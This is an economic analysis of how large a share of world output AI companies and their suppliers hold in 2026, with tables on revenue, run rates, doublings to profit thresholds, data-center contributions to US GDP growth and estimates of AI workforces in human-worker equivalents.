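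So far, prices suggest that AI companies pass on most of the gains. The price of a given level of performance falls 97% a year, much faster than the erosion Nordhaus found, and Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that AI companies' gross margins on running their models are positive but modest. However, that price index follows the cheapest model at each level. A company that always had the best model could keep charging a high price for it while its older models became almost free. The gains may also go to other companies in the supply chain, since Carpinelli and colleagues describe AI hardware as a set of oligopolies with high profit margins. Nordhaus's 2% seems a reasonable guess if several models are nearly equal, but a poor one if one company keeps a lasting lead.

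A profit threshold can correspond to very different total gains from AI, depending on the capture rate, the share of those gains that a company keeps as profit. Suppose a company's extra profit equals 1% of world output, the main threshold in the Windfall Clause. The gains from its AI are worth roughly 45% of world output if it captures 2.2% of them, but about 3% if it captures 32%.

### Three ways to assign the credit

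We could credit the AI company in the example with its sales, the value added of every business that uses its models, or the output that the world would lose if the models vanished. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical world made up entirely of law firms like this one and their suppliers, all using the same AI company. World output would then be $130 million per law firm.

| Attribution rule | Credit to the AI company | Share of world output |
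|---|---|---|
| Sales of the AI company | $10m | 8% |
| Value added of everything that uses its models | $100m | 77% |
| Output lost, if the law firm can switch to an equally good rival | About $0 | About 0% |
| Output lost, if it goes back to its old methods | $30m | 23% |
| Output lost, if it can't work at all | $110m | 85% |

By its own value added, the same company would have 2.6% of world output.

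Sales are the easiest of these to find, but they include what the AI company pays for computing, and they fall when it cuts its prices. The users' value added is more seriously flawed, because the law firm also depends on electricity, an office and a word processor, and the same argument would credit each of those suppliers with the whole $100 million. These credits would add up to far more than world output. The rule also treats a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI the same as one where a single clerk has a subscription.

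The output that would be lost without AI is closest to what people usually mean by AI's contribution, but no accounts record it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* tries to estimate AI's effect indirectly, through statistical modeling. In its baseline model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but this result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

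Highfill and colleagues cite an experiment in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour, so taking the assistant away would cut their output by about 12%. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) caution in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a gain on one task often doesn't carry over to the whole firm, because other steps delay the work.

The $30 million loss in the table also depends on the rented chips standing idle. If the cloud provider rented them to another customer at the same price, the loss would be $23.4 million.

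An AI company's value added is the most useful of these figures for judging what it could direct to its own purposes. Lost output is a better guide to what its customers might concede to keep their access, and it can grow while the AI company's sales stay flat. In the first year, the law firm's staff still remember how to work without the model, and losing it would cost the firm about $30 million. After ten years of hiring people who have never worked without it, the loss could be much closer to $110 million, at least until the firm had retrained them.

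## How large a share do AI companies hold today?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest companies whose main business is selling AI models, together take in about $131 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output. That figure is the sum of their run rates, which are recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

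Run rates are volatile. Anthropic's is its last 28 days of usage fees multiplied by 13, plus a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one busy month can raise it a lot. Anthropic's run rate rose about 14% in October alone. Actual sales for July to September give lower figures. In the table, Anthropic's sales come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and OpenAI's come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

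| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| That revenue × 4 | $67.8bn | $40bn |
| As % of world output ($128tn) | 0.053% | 0.031% |
| Latest run rate | $81bn | $50bn |
| As % of world output | 0.063% | 0.039% |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $0.6bn | $10.9bn (adjusted) |

OpenAI is private, so its numbers come from leaks, which don't always agree. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but the company later told investors it had ended the month at roughly $50 billion.

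The two companies also count sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue, but OpenAI would record $80 on some of its partner sales. Value added would be the same for both, because it excludes the $20 as a cost of making the sale.

These reports don't give either company's value added, but Anthropic's results allow a minimum estimate. Its adjusted operating income for the quarter was $2.5 billion. That figure is before deducting stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Neither cost is a purchase from another firm, so neither reduces value added, which was at least $2.5 billion plus cash wages and depreciation. At that rate, value added would be at least $10 billion a year, or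 0.008% of world output.

OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the quarter and took in $10 billion in revenue. Unless cash wages and depreciation made up more than half of that spending, it bought more from other firms than it sold, so its value added by this method was negative. National accounts would show a higher figure because they count the cost of developing a new model as investment. If $12 billion of the spending went on new models, OpenAI's value added would be $12 billion higher. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion, higher than the roughly $11 billion implied by these figures.

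### The largest technology companies

The companies that supply AI developers with chips and computing, or run AI labs of their own, are much bigger. The table uses their annual results for 2025, except that Microsoft's year ended in June 2025 and Nvidia's in January 2026. The percentages are shares of 2025 world output, which was $118.2 trillion.

| Company | Revenue | % of world output | Profit after tax | % of world output |
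|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $717bn | 0.61% | $78bn | 0.07% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $403bn | 0.34% | $132bn | 0.11% |
| Microsoft | $282bn | 0.24% | $102bn | 0.09% |
| Nvidia | $216bn | 0.18% | $120bn | 0.10% |
| Meta | $201bn | 0.17% | $60bn | 0.05% |

Alphabet, the most profitable of the five, would have to earn nine times as much to reach 1% of world output. It has passed the Windfall Clause's first threshold, 0.1% of world output, and would have owed at least $138 million for the year if it had signed the clause.

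Most of this business is not AI, and only Nvidia's accounts come close to separating AI revenue from the rest. About nine-tenths of Nvidia's sales are data-center products, mainly AI chips. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% in a year. Four such quarters would equal 0.14% of world output, but the division also hosts ordinary websites and databases. Ehsan notes that Amazon doesn't disclose how much of this revenue comes from Anthropic. Google's cloud revenue grew 103%.

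Adding these revenues together would count some money more than once, since Anthropic pays Amazon for computing and Amazon pays chipmakers. Amazon and Alphabet also invest in Anthropic, which spends some of that money on their cloud services.

Those investments also distort profits. Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. That gain is larger than OpenAI's annual revenue, but it adds nothing to GDP because a rise in share value isn't production. A few such quarters could push a company past a warning threshold based on profit even if its output stayed the same.

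### How many doublings away?

The distance from a company's current size to a threshold is easiest to understand in doublings:

number of doublings = log₂(threshold ÷ current size)

World output is $128 trillion, so 1% of it is $1.28 trillion. That is 15.8 times Anthropic's run rate, which would have to double about four times to reach 1%.

The 0.25% and 1% lines apply to profit, so the table compares the large technology companies' profits with them. Anthropic and OpenAI have operating losses, and using their revenue instead makes them look closer to these lines than they are. The 50% line applies to output, so for that line the table uses revenue for every company and GDP for countries.

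| | Size used for 0.25% and 1% | Doublings to 0.25% | Doublings to 1% | Size used for 50% | Doublings to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81bn | 2.0 | 4.0 | $81bn | 9.6 |
| OpenAI | $50bn | 2.7 | 4.7 | $50bn | 10.3 |
| Alphabet | $132bn | 1.3 | 3.3 | $403bn | 7.3 |
| Nvidia | $120bn | 1.4 | 3.4 | $216bn | 8.2 |
| Microsoft | $102bn | 1.6 | 3.6 | $282bn | 7.8 |
| Amazon | $78bn | 2.0 | 4.0 | $717bn | 6.5 |
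| Meta | $60bn | 2.4 | 4.4 | $201bn | 8.3 |
| China | – | Passed | Passed | $21.55tn | 1.6 |
| United States | – | Passed | Passed | $32.64tn | 1.0 |

This calculation assumes world output is fixed, so any gain for one actor is a loss for another. If a company's growth adds to the total instead, the company reaches half of world output only when it produces as much as everyone else combined. Each company would then need about one more doubling than under the fixed-output assumption, and the United States would need 1.5 doublings instead of 1.0.

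Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 12 times its level a year earlier and 47% higher than in the second quarter. The IMF forecasts that world output will grow 3.1% this year after inflation, as reported in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The next table shows how long Anthropic's run rate would take to reach each line if world output stayed at $128 trillion.

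| Anthropic's growth | Time to 0.25% | Time to 1% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter, as in July–September | 11 months | 1.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Tripling every year | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 6.1 years |
| 30% a year | 5.2 years | 10.5 years | 25 years |

These are extrapolations, not forecasts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, does a similar calculation. It reports that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years, a projection the paper calls "very naive".

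Growth has slowed since then, with the combined run rate up only about a quarter since August. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, a pace that doubles it every 2.3 months, but 47% in the third, which doubles it every 5.4 months. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, but its run rate was then flat for two months and ended November about 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini attributes this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, when Google and Amazon had just released models that users liked.

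Existing customers can't keep raising their spending at the recent rate either. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. The London law firm that bills $130 million a year and spends $10 million on AI would spend $90 million after one ninefold rise and $810 million after a second, which is six times its billings. Price cuts also slow growth, and they cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

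You and Bye explain how growth could still continue. New products usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They suggest that the 2026 surge may have come from coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, which became good enough for wide use in late 2025. If AI then learned to run large projects or do most office work, each advance could start another S-curve. Otherwise, they expect growth to fall eventually toward the 20–30% a year of mature technology companies.

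Anthropic's revenue needs only two more doublings to pass 0.25% of world output, so it could plausibly get there within a few years even if growth slowed a lot. The recent growth rate is much weaker evidence about whether it could reach 50%. After about three doublings Anthropic would be as large as Amazon is now, and it would then have to double another six and a half times at sizes no company has ever reached.

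### Market value and personal fortunes

Investors are paying for some of that growth in advance. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). By December 4, its shares traded 45% above their $83 offering price, which implies a value of about $1.6 trillion. OpenAI's latest fundraising valued it at $1.25 trillion (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was valued at $1.75 trillion when it listed in June (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). In October, a Fortune headline described Nvidia as a $5 trillion company.

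These values are stocks rather than annual flows, so the fair comparison for Anthropic's $1.6 trillion is with the world's productive capital, which is about $400 trillion. Anthropic's share would be 0.4%.

The share price contains some information about future output shares. If investors will pay 20 times a mature company's yearly profit, Anthropic would need to earn a profit of $80 billion a year, or 0.06% of world output, to justify its present value. A company with profits equal to 1% of world output would be worth about $26 trillion at the same multiple, 16 times Anthropic's present value. Investors therefore seem to regard profits on that scale as unlikely, very distant, or likely to go to another company.

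Musk's fortune is also a stock of wealth, not a yearly flow like world output. It was $700 billion in January and has probably grown since SpaceX listed. A 5% annual return on $700 billion would be $35 billion, or about 0.03% of world output.

### The United States and China

So far, the AI boom has barely changed the United States' and China's shares of world output. In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States produced about $26 trillion and China about $18 trillion. The IMF puts world output that year at $102.7 trillion, so the two countries' shares were about 25% and 18%. They are now 25.5% and 16.8%.

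China's share fell even though its economy grew faster. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) gives expected 2026 growth, after inflation, of 4.16% in China and 2.10% in the United States. But a share at market exchange rates also depends on prices and currencies. If China's output rises 4% while its prices fall 1% and the yuan loses 2% against the dollar, its GDP in dollars rises only about 1%.

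Statistics Times expects China's lead over the United States to keep widening when measured at purchasing power parity, which removes most of this effect. Which country is pulling ahead therefore depends on the exchange-rate method used.

We can't infer much about AI from either trend yet. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate equals only 0.4% of US GDP, and a modest change in the yuan's exchange rate can move China's measured output by more than that.

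## How much of US growth from 2024 to 2026 came from building AI data centers?

AI companies' sales are still small compared with the US economy, but the industry's spending on data centers, computers and software is large enough to affect national growth. After subtracting imports, economists attribute up to a fifth of US growth in the first nine months of 2025 to this kind of investment, and about a third in early 2026. Estimates that don't subtract imports reach 92%. Nearly all of these figures include ordinary business software and office computers, so the share due to data centers alone is smaller.

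### How a small sector can produce most of the growth

A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion, of which $40 billion (4%) is data-center investment. If that investment rises 30% in a year, it adds $12 billion, or 1.2 percentage points of growth. Whether that is most of the country's growth depends on how much the other $960 billion grows.

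| Rest of the economy | Change in the rest | Total growth | Data centers' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% | +$28.8bn | 4.1% | 29% |
| Grows 0.1% | +$1.0bn | 1.3% | 93% |
| Shrinks 0.5% | –$4.8bn | 0.7% | 167% |

The country builds the same data centers in all three cases. Their share of growth varies widely when growth is slow, so percentage points are a better basis for comparison.

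Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If the country spends $52 billion on data centers again the next year, they add nothing to growth, even though just as much is being built. If spending drops back to $40 billion, the decline takes about 1.2 points off growth.

### Why imported chips come off the total

Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

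Investment here includes everything American firms buy as capital, wherever it was made. An imported server rack, like the one in the law-firm example, adds as much to imports as to investment, so it leaves US GDP unchanged. This matters a great deal for AI because about 90% of the equipment for high-technology sectors comes from abroad, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026).

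GDP calculations subtract imported AI equipment but also count it in investment or in firms' stocks of goods, so the subtraction doesn't mean that imports shrink the economy. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites analysts who calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026. The article concludes that AI investment is holding growth back, but it omits the equipment's contribution to investment or stocks.

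### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

Computers made almost no difference to US growth in 2024. *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2025), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives the growth that came from everything except final sales of computers. That growth was 3.62, 3.41 and 1.66 percentage points in the last three quarters of 2024. Total growth in those quarters was about 3.6%, 3.3% and 1.9%, so computers contributed about zero, –0.1 and 0.2 points after subtracting imports. The series leaves out software and buildings, and it doesn't separate AI servers from laptops.

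Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only 4% of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Without those categories, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. Growth averaged about 1.6% over the two quarters, so these investments contributed around 1.5 points. Furman did not subtract imports.

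Furman thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other sectors would have grown more. His "very rough" guess was that this could have made up about half of what the boom provided. On that guess, the economy would still have grown by a little over 0.8% without the boom, and the boom's net effect would be closer to 46% of growth than 92%.

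In the St. Louis Fed analysis *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Patro and Rubinton (2026) extended the period to the first nine months of 2025 and covered a broader set of categories, including research and development. They concluded that AI-related investment had contributed significantly to growth.

Carpinelli and colleagues covered the same nine months but subtracted imports of computers and parts. Subtracting these imports lowered technology investment's contribution to first-quarter growth from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average contribution at around 20% of growth, although their rounded figures give closer to 15%. For the first half alone, the same figures give about 28%, compared with Furman's 92%.

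The share then fell further because consumers started spending more. Axios' *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy* (2025) attributed the third quarter's growth mainly to consumer spending, not to a surge in AI investment. By Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, consumer spending added 2.4 percentage points to growth that quarter, 12 times as much as technology investment did after subtracting imports.

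In the last quarter of 2025, imports canceled most of the boost from a strong rise in investment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports Federal Reserve economists' estimates that AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth and net imports of equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. BEA earlier estimated total growth for the quarter at 0.7%, which would make AI's share 20%. Its estimate is now 0.2%, which would make the share 70%.

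### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how much is spent on building AI data centers, not how much that spending adds to growth. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP, counts only the spending above that trend as AI, and adds data-center construction and networking equipment. The total was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $250 billion a year, including imports. This total is much smaller than Furman's 4% because it leaves out software and computer spending up to the trend.

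Official statistics don't list data-center networking separately, so Epoch AI estimated it from company accounts and market research. For example, it put the world market for data-center Ethernet switches at $36 billion a year and assumed that the United States bought 70% of them, or about $25 billion.

Soto and colleagues calculated a contribution to growth for the same quarter in their Federal Reserve note. They added up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers are for households, they reduced the import figure using the split between capital goods and consumer goods in trade as a whole. If $60 billion of imports were capital goods and $40 billion were consumer goods, they would count 60% of the computer imports.

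Building AI data centers contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% total growth, or 35%, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports. Before that subtraction, the contribution was about 1.18 points, or 56%. Soto and colleagues warn that the power category includes electrical work unrelated to AI. Their import adjustment may also be too small, because computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports. The rest includes cooling systems and electrical equipment.

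Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compared the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier and tried three definitions:

- All information-processing equipment, software and data-center construction accounted for 50% of growth. This category includes photocopiers and medical instruments.
- A narrower version, with only computers and software, gave 44%.
- After subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors, the figure was 36%.

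Knightley prefers the last one and rounds it down to a third, because some of this spending has nothing to do with AI.

US growth in the third quarter of 2026 was the fastest in three years. BEA first estimated it at 3.4% and then raised the estimate to 4.3%, which Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes partly to AI construction and software. But *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (IANS, 2026) reports that much of the change in investment came from new data on software prices. A lower price estimate raises measured growth even if firms spend no more.

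EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, which would be 30% of a 4.3% growth rate. But almost none of that contribution may have come from American production. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, found that computer and software investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted.

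Chinn's comparison could understate the net effect in any one quarter because it leaves out inventories. A chip that arrives in September and sits in a warehouse counts as an import immediately, but it doesn't count as computer investment until a firm installs it. Until then, it adds to inventories.

### Why the answers differ

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Points of growth | Share of growth |
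|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED | April–December 2024 | Computers | Yes | About 0 | About 0% |
| Furman | January–June 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | No | 1.5 | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | January–September 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | Yes | 0.4 | 15–20% |
| Soto and colleagues | October–December 2025 | Software, computers, data centers, power | Yes | 0.14 | 20–70% |
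| Soto and colleagues | January–March 2026 | Software, computers, data centers, power | Yes | 0.73 | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to April–June 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Yes | – | 36% |
| Econbrowser | July–September 2026 | Computers and software | Yes | About 0 | About 0% |

Furman's 92% measures how much of the growth in GDP was matched by extra spending on technology, wherever the technology was made. The import-adjusted estimates are better for judging how much the boom added to production inside the United States. Epoch AI's 0.8% is the share of the economy's annual spending that now goes into AI infrastructure, which is more relevant to how many workers and how much money would have to move if building stopped.

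Much of the disagreement is about software. American firms invest about three times as much in software as in computer hardware, so a modest percentage rise in software investment can add as much to growth as a much larger rise in spending on servers. Much of this software has no close connection to data centers. The results for computers alone suggest that most data-center hardware adds little to US GDP when firms install it, because so much of it is imported.

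Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the value added of technology industries, instead of investment. Computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design contributed 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in that half-year. This estimate is higher than their import-adjusted investment figure because it includes services that firms sold using computers they already owned. It also includes many IT services that aren't AI.

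None of these methods shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Some evidence supports Furman's guess about lost growth elsewhere. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, writes that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in some areas can't find construction workers. Knightley found that business investment outside technology fell year over year for six quarters in a row.

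The boom has also raised growth in ways that these figures don't include. Rising technology share prices have made richer households wealthier, and they spend some of the gain. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites research attributing about half of consumption growth in 2025 to higher household wealth, though not all of the increase in wealth came from AI.

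Technology investment seems to have contributed about a third of the growth in American production in the first half of 2026. The share from data centers alone was smaller.

### What the companies are spending

Carpinelli and colleagues report that capital spending by eight large technology companies rose from $245 billion in 2024 to more than $275 billion in just the first nine months of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone spent about $410 billion in all of 2025.

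Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That adds up to as much as $740 billion, or 0.6% of world output.

The planned increase of $330 billion equals about 1% of US GDP, but that doesn't mean it adds a percentage point to US growth. The companies' spending totals are worldwide, and only about half of the world's data-center capacity is in the United States. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, because the company also owns warehouses and delivery infrastructure. But the totals can miss data centers that the companies lease from others.

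### Does the boom tie the government to the industry?

Amodei argues that data centers' large share of growth gives the government a political interest in the technology companies' success. He thinks this creates perverse incentives, which he already sees in the companies' reluctance to criticize the government and the government's opposition to regulating AI. He attributes the growth to companies investing in anticipation of future gains, and says AI's own productivity doesn't yet account for much of it.

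The tariff exemptions are some of the best evidence that the government relies on the building boom for growth, since that reliance would give it a strong reason to grant them. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, and Axios reports that the Trump administration has largely shielded many of them from its broad tariffs. President Trump also takes credit for the growth. When the third-quarter figures came out, five days before the midterm elections, he told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well", as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

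But the government has other reasons to favor the industry. Knightley notes that it sees AI as critical to national security and competition with China. Congress approved $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, before ChatGPT came out and the AI boom began. The exemptions may also reflect the lack of American suppliers, since a tariff on servers that no one makes in the US would mostly raise costs for American buyers.

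The industry hasn't always got the policies it wanted. A 15% tariff on polysilicon products, which Kommersant says include equipment for powering data centers, took effect on December 4. The boom has also created political problems. Housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, and many economists blame AI spending for most of the one-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates over the past year, although Baker isn't sure they are right.

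Amodei's point about silence could support the opposite conclusion, that the government has power over technology companies, if they avoid criticizing it because they need tariff exemptions and light regulation. The government and the companies can depend on each other at the same time, and both kinds of dependence would discourage regulation, but only the government's dependence on the companies would be a sign that the companies were becoming dangerously powerful.

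The government's exposure to a fall in data center building is also smaller than the 92% figure suggests. If the AI infrastructure spending that Epoch AI measures halved in a year, investment would directly fall by 0.4% of GDP. If two-thirds of that was imported, US production would fall by only about 0.13% of GDP. The stock market is a bigger risk. Chinn estimated in August that if share prices fell enough to leave household wealth flat over 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. He thought a fall of around 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat. This gives politicians a reason to worry about anything that might frighten investors in AI companies, including regulation.

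AI investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so even a large contribution can also disappear quickly. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, expects AI investment to slow in 2027, according to Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026). 牛 (2026) points out in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%* that some of the building relies on debt, so higher borrowing costs could slow it. Fiori and colleagues think the AI boom could last longer than earlier technology booms, because companies are racing to accumulate computing power and there is no clear limit on how much they will want.

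Even a lasting boom would be weak evidence of how much output the AI companies control. When Microsoft builds a data center, the construction counts as the builders' output and the chips count as the chipmakers'. Microsoft decides where the money goes, which is a form of economic power. But no single company could stop the boom by withdrawing, because its competitors would still be building.

Data centers matter more for output shares once they are running than while they are being built. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that renting out a fully used rack for about a year can pay back its cost, so annual revenue from new data centers could be about as large as the investment in them. They expect this revenue to add a similar amount to GDP, assuming that demand stays high and most of the services are sold to final users. Unlike the contribution from construction, this output would continue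 after building slowed, and it would belong to the companies that own the data centers and run the models.

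## Can an AI workforce be counted in human workers?

An AI company earns revenue when customers use its models, but not when its own staff do. For example, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A government that ran AI systems in its ministries or its army would have no sales to measure.

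One way around this problem is to estimate how many people it would take to do the work that an actor's AI systems can do at once. This estimate is also relevant to 80,000 Hours' concern that small groups could take on projects that used to need huge staffs, such as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers". Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models generated in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

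Epoch AI estimated the tokens from OpenAI's chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, for running models rather than developing them. Allowing for idle time, those chips perform about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

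Usage figures point to the lower end of that range. ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter for companies that build GPT-5 into their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got about 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a human working day is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours:

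19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to get the same thing done. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has measured how long software tasks take people. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a day's work takes it 0.8 to 8 million:

19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 24 million workers

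Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range for METR's tasks, so it depends heavily on software work. Other kinds of work would give different estimates. For example, GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts.

An older method compares chips with brains. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, OpenAI's chips matched only about 100,000 brains. This is 70 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate, not around 500 times smaller as Epoch AI says. Part of the gap arises because chips run day and night, so they could do the work of about 350,000 people on eight-hour shifts. The uncertainty in the brain figure is large enough to explain much of the remaining gap, which is about 20-fold.

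Two bloggers have made similar estimates for the whole world. Milkweed's *Compute as People* used the cost of running AI on METR's tasks and concluded that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labor. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumed that a digital employee generates 100 tokens a second continuously, and calculated that 3.6 million chips could support 6.8 million of them in early 2026. All of these estimates are easier to compare as hours of human work per hour of chip time.

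| Method | Hours of human work from one chip in an hour |
|---|---|
| Brain computation | 0.24 |
| 01.me | 1.9 |
| Milkweed | 2 |
| Epoch AI, combined | 4.9 |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed only | 55 |

I would put most weight on the middle three rows, because they start from what AI agents do or cost.

### An update for 2026

OpenAI has many more chips now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, about half of them to run models. At the October estimate's ratio of workers to chips, that would be about 13 million workers.

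OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Because chips also become more cost-effective each year, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that OpenAI's computing power would grow about fourfold. If it did, OpenAI can now run the equivalent of about 50 million human workers by Epoch AI's conversion rate, or 20 million by Milkweed's. Scaling the original 90% interval in the same way gives 3 million to 2 billion.

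This update assumes that each AI worker needs as much computing as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, so the same chips can now do much more 2025-quality work. But newer models also take on harder tasks, which can use more computing. 01.me forecasts that through 2027 companies will put their efficiency gains into better models rather than more AI workers.

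Token counts offer a rough check for the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI providers process about 5 billion tokens a second. Most of these are tokens the models read. If one token in nine is output, the models write about 49 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 6 to 61 million workers based on METR's tasks. The estimate reflects actual use in early 2026, and token use has been growing about tenfold a year.

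The AI workforce could soon be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models. If those agents worked around the clock, they would cover 100 to 510 million eight-hour shifts a day.

A headcount also leaves out differences in speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million AI systems that each think 50 times as fast as a human. They would do as much thinking as 50 million systems running at human speed, but could finish a year-long project in about a week if nothing else delayed them.

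### Why a share of workers isn't a share of output

The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, about 1 billion of whom are knowledge workers. OpenAI's 7 million digital workers in 2025 equaled 0.2% of all workers. Fifty million would equal 1.4% of all workers, or 5% of knowledge workers.

If each of those 50 million digital workers produced as much as the average human worker, about $36,000 a year, together they would produce $1.8 trillion a year. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, or $1,000 per digital worker.

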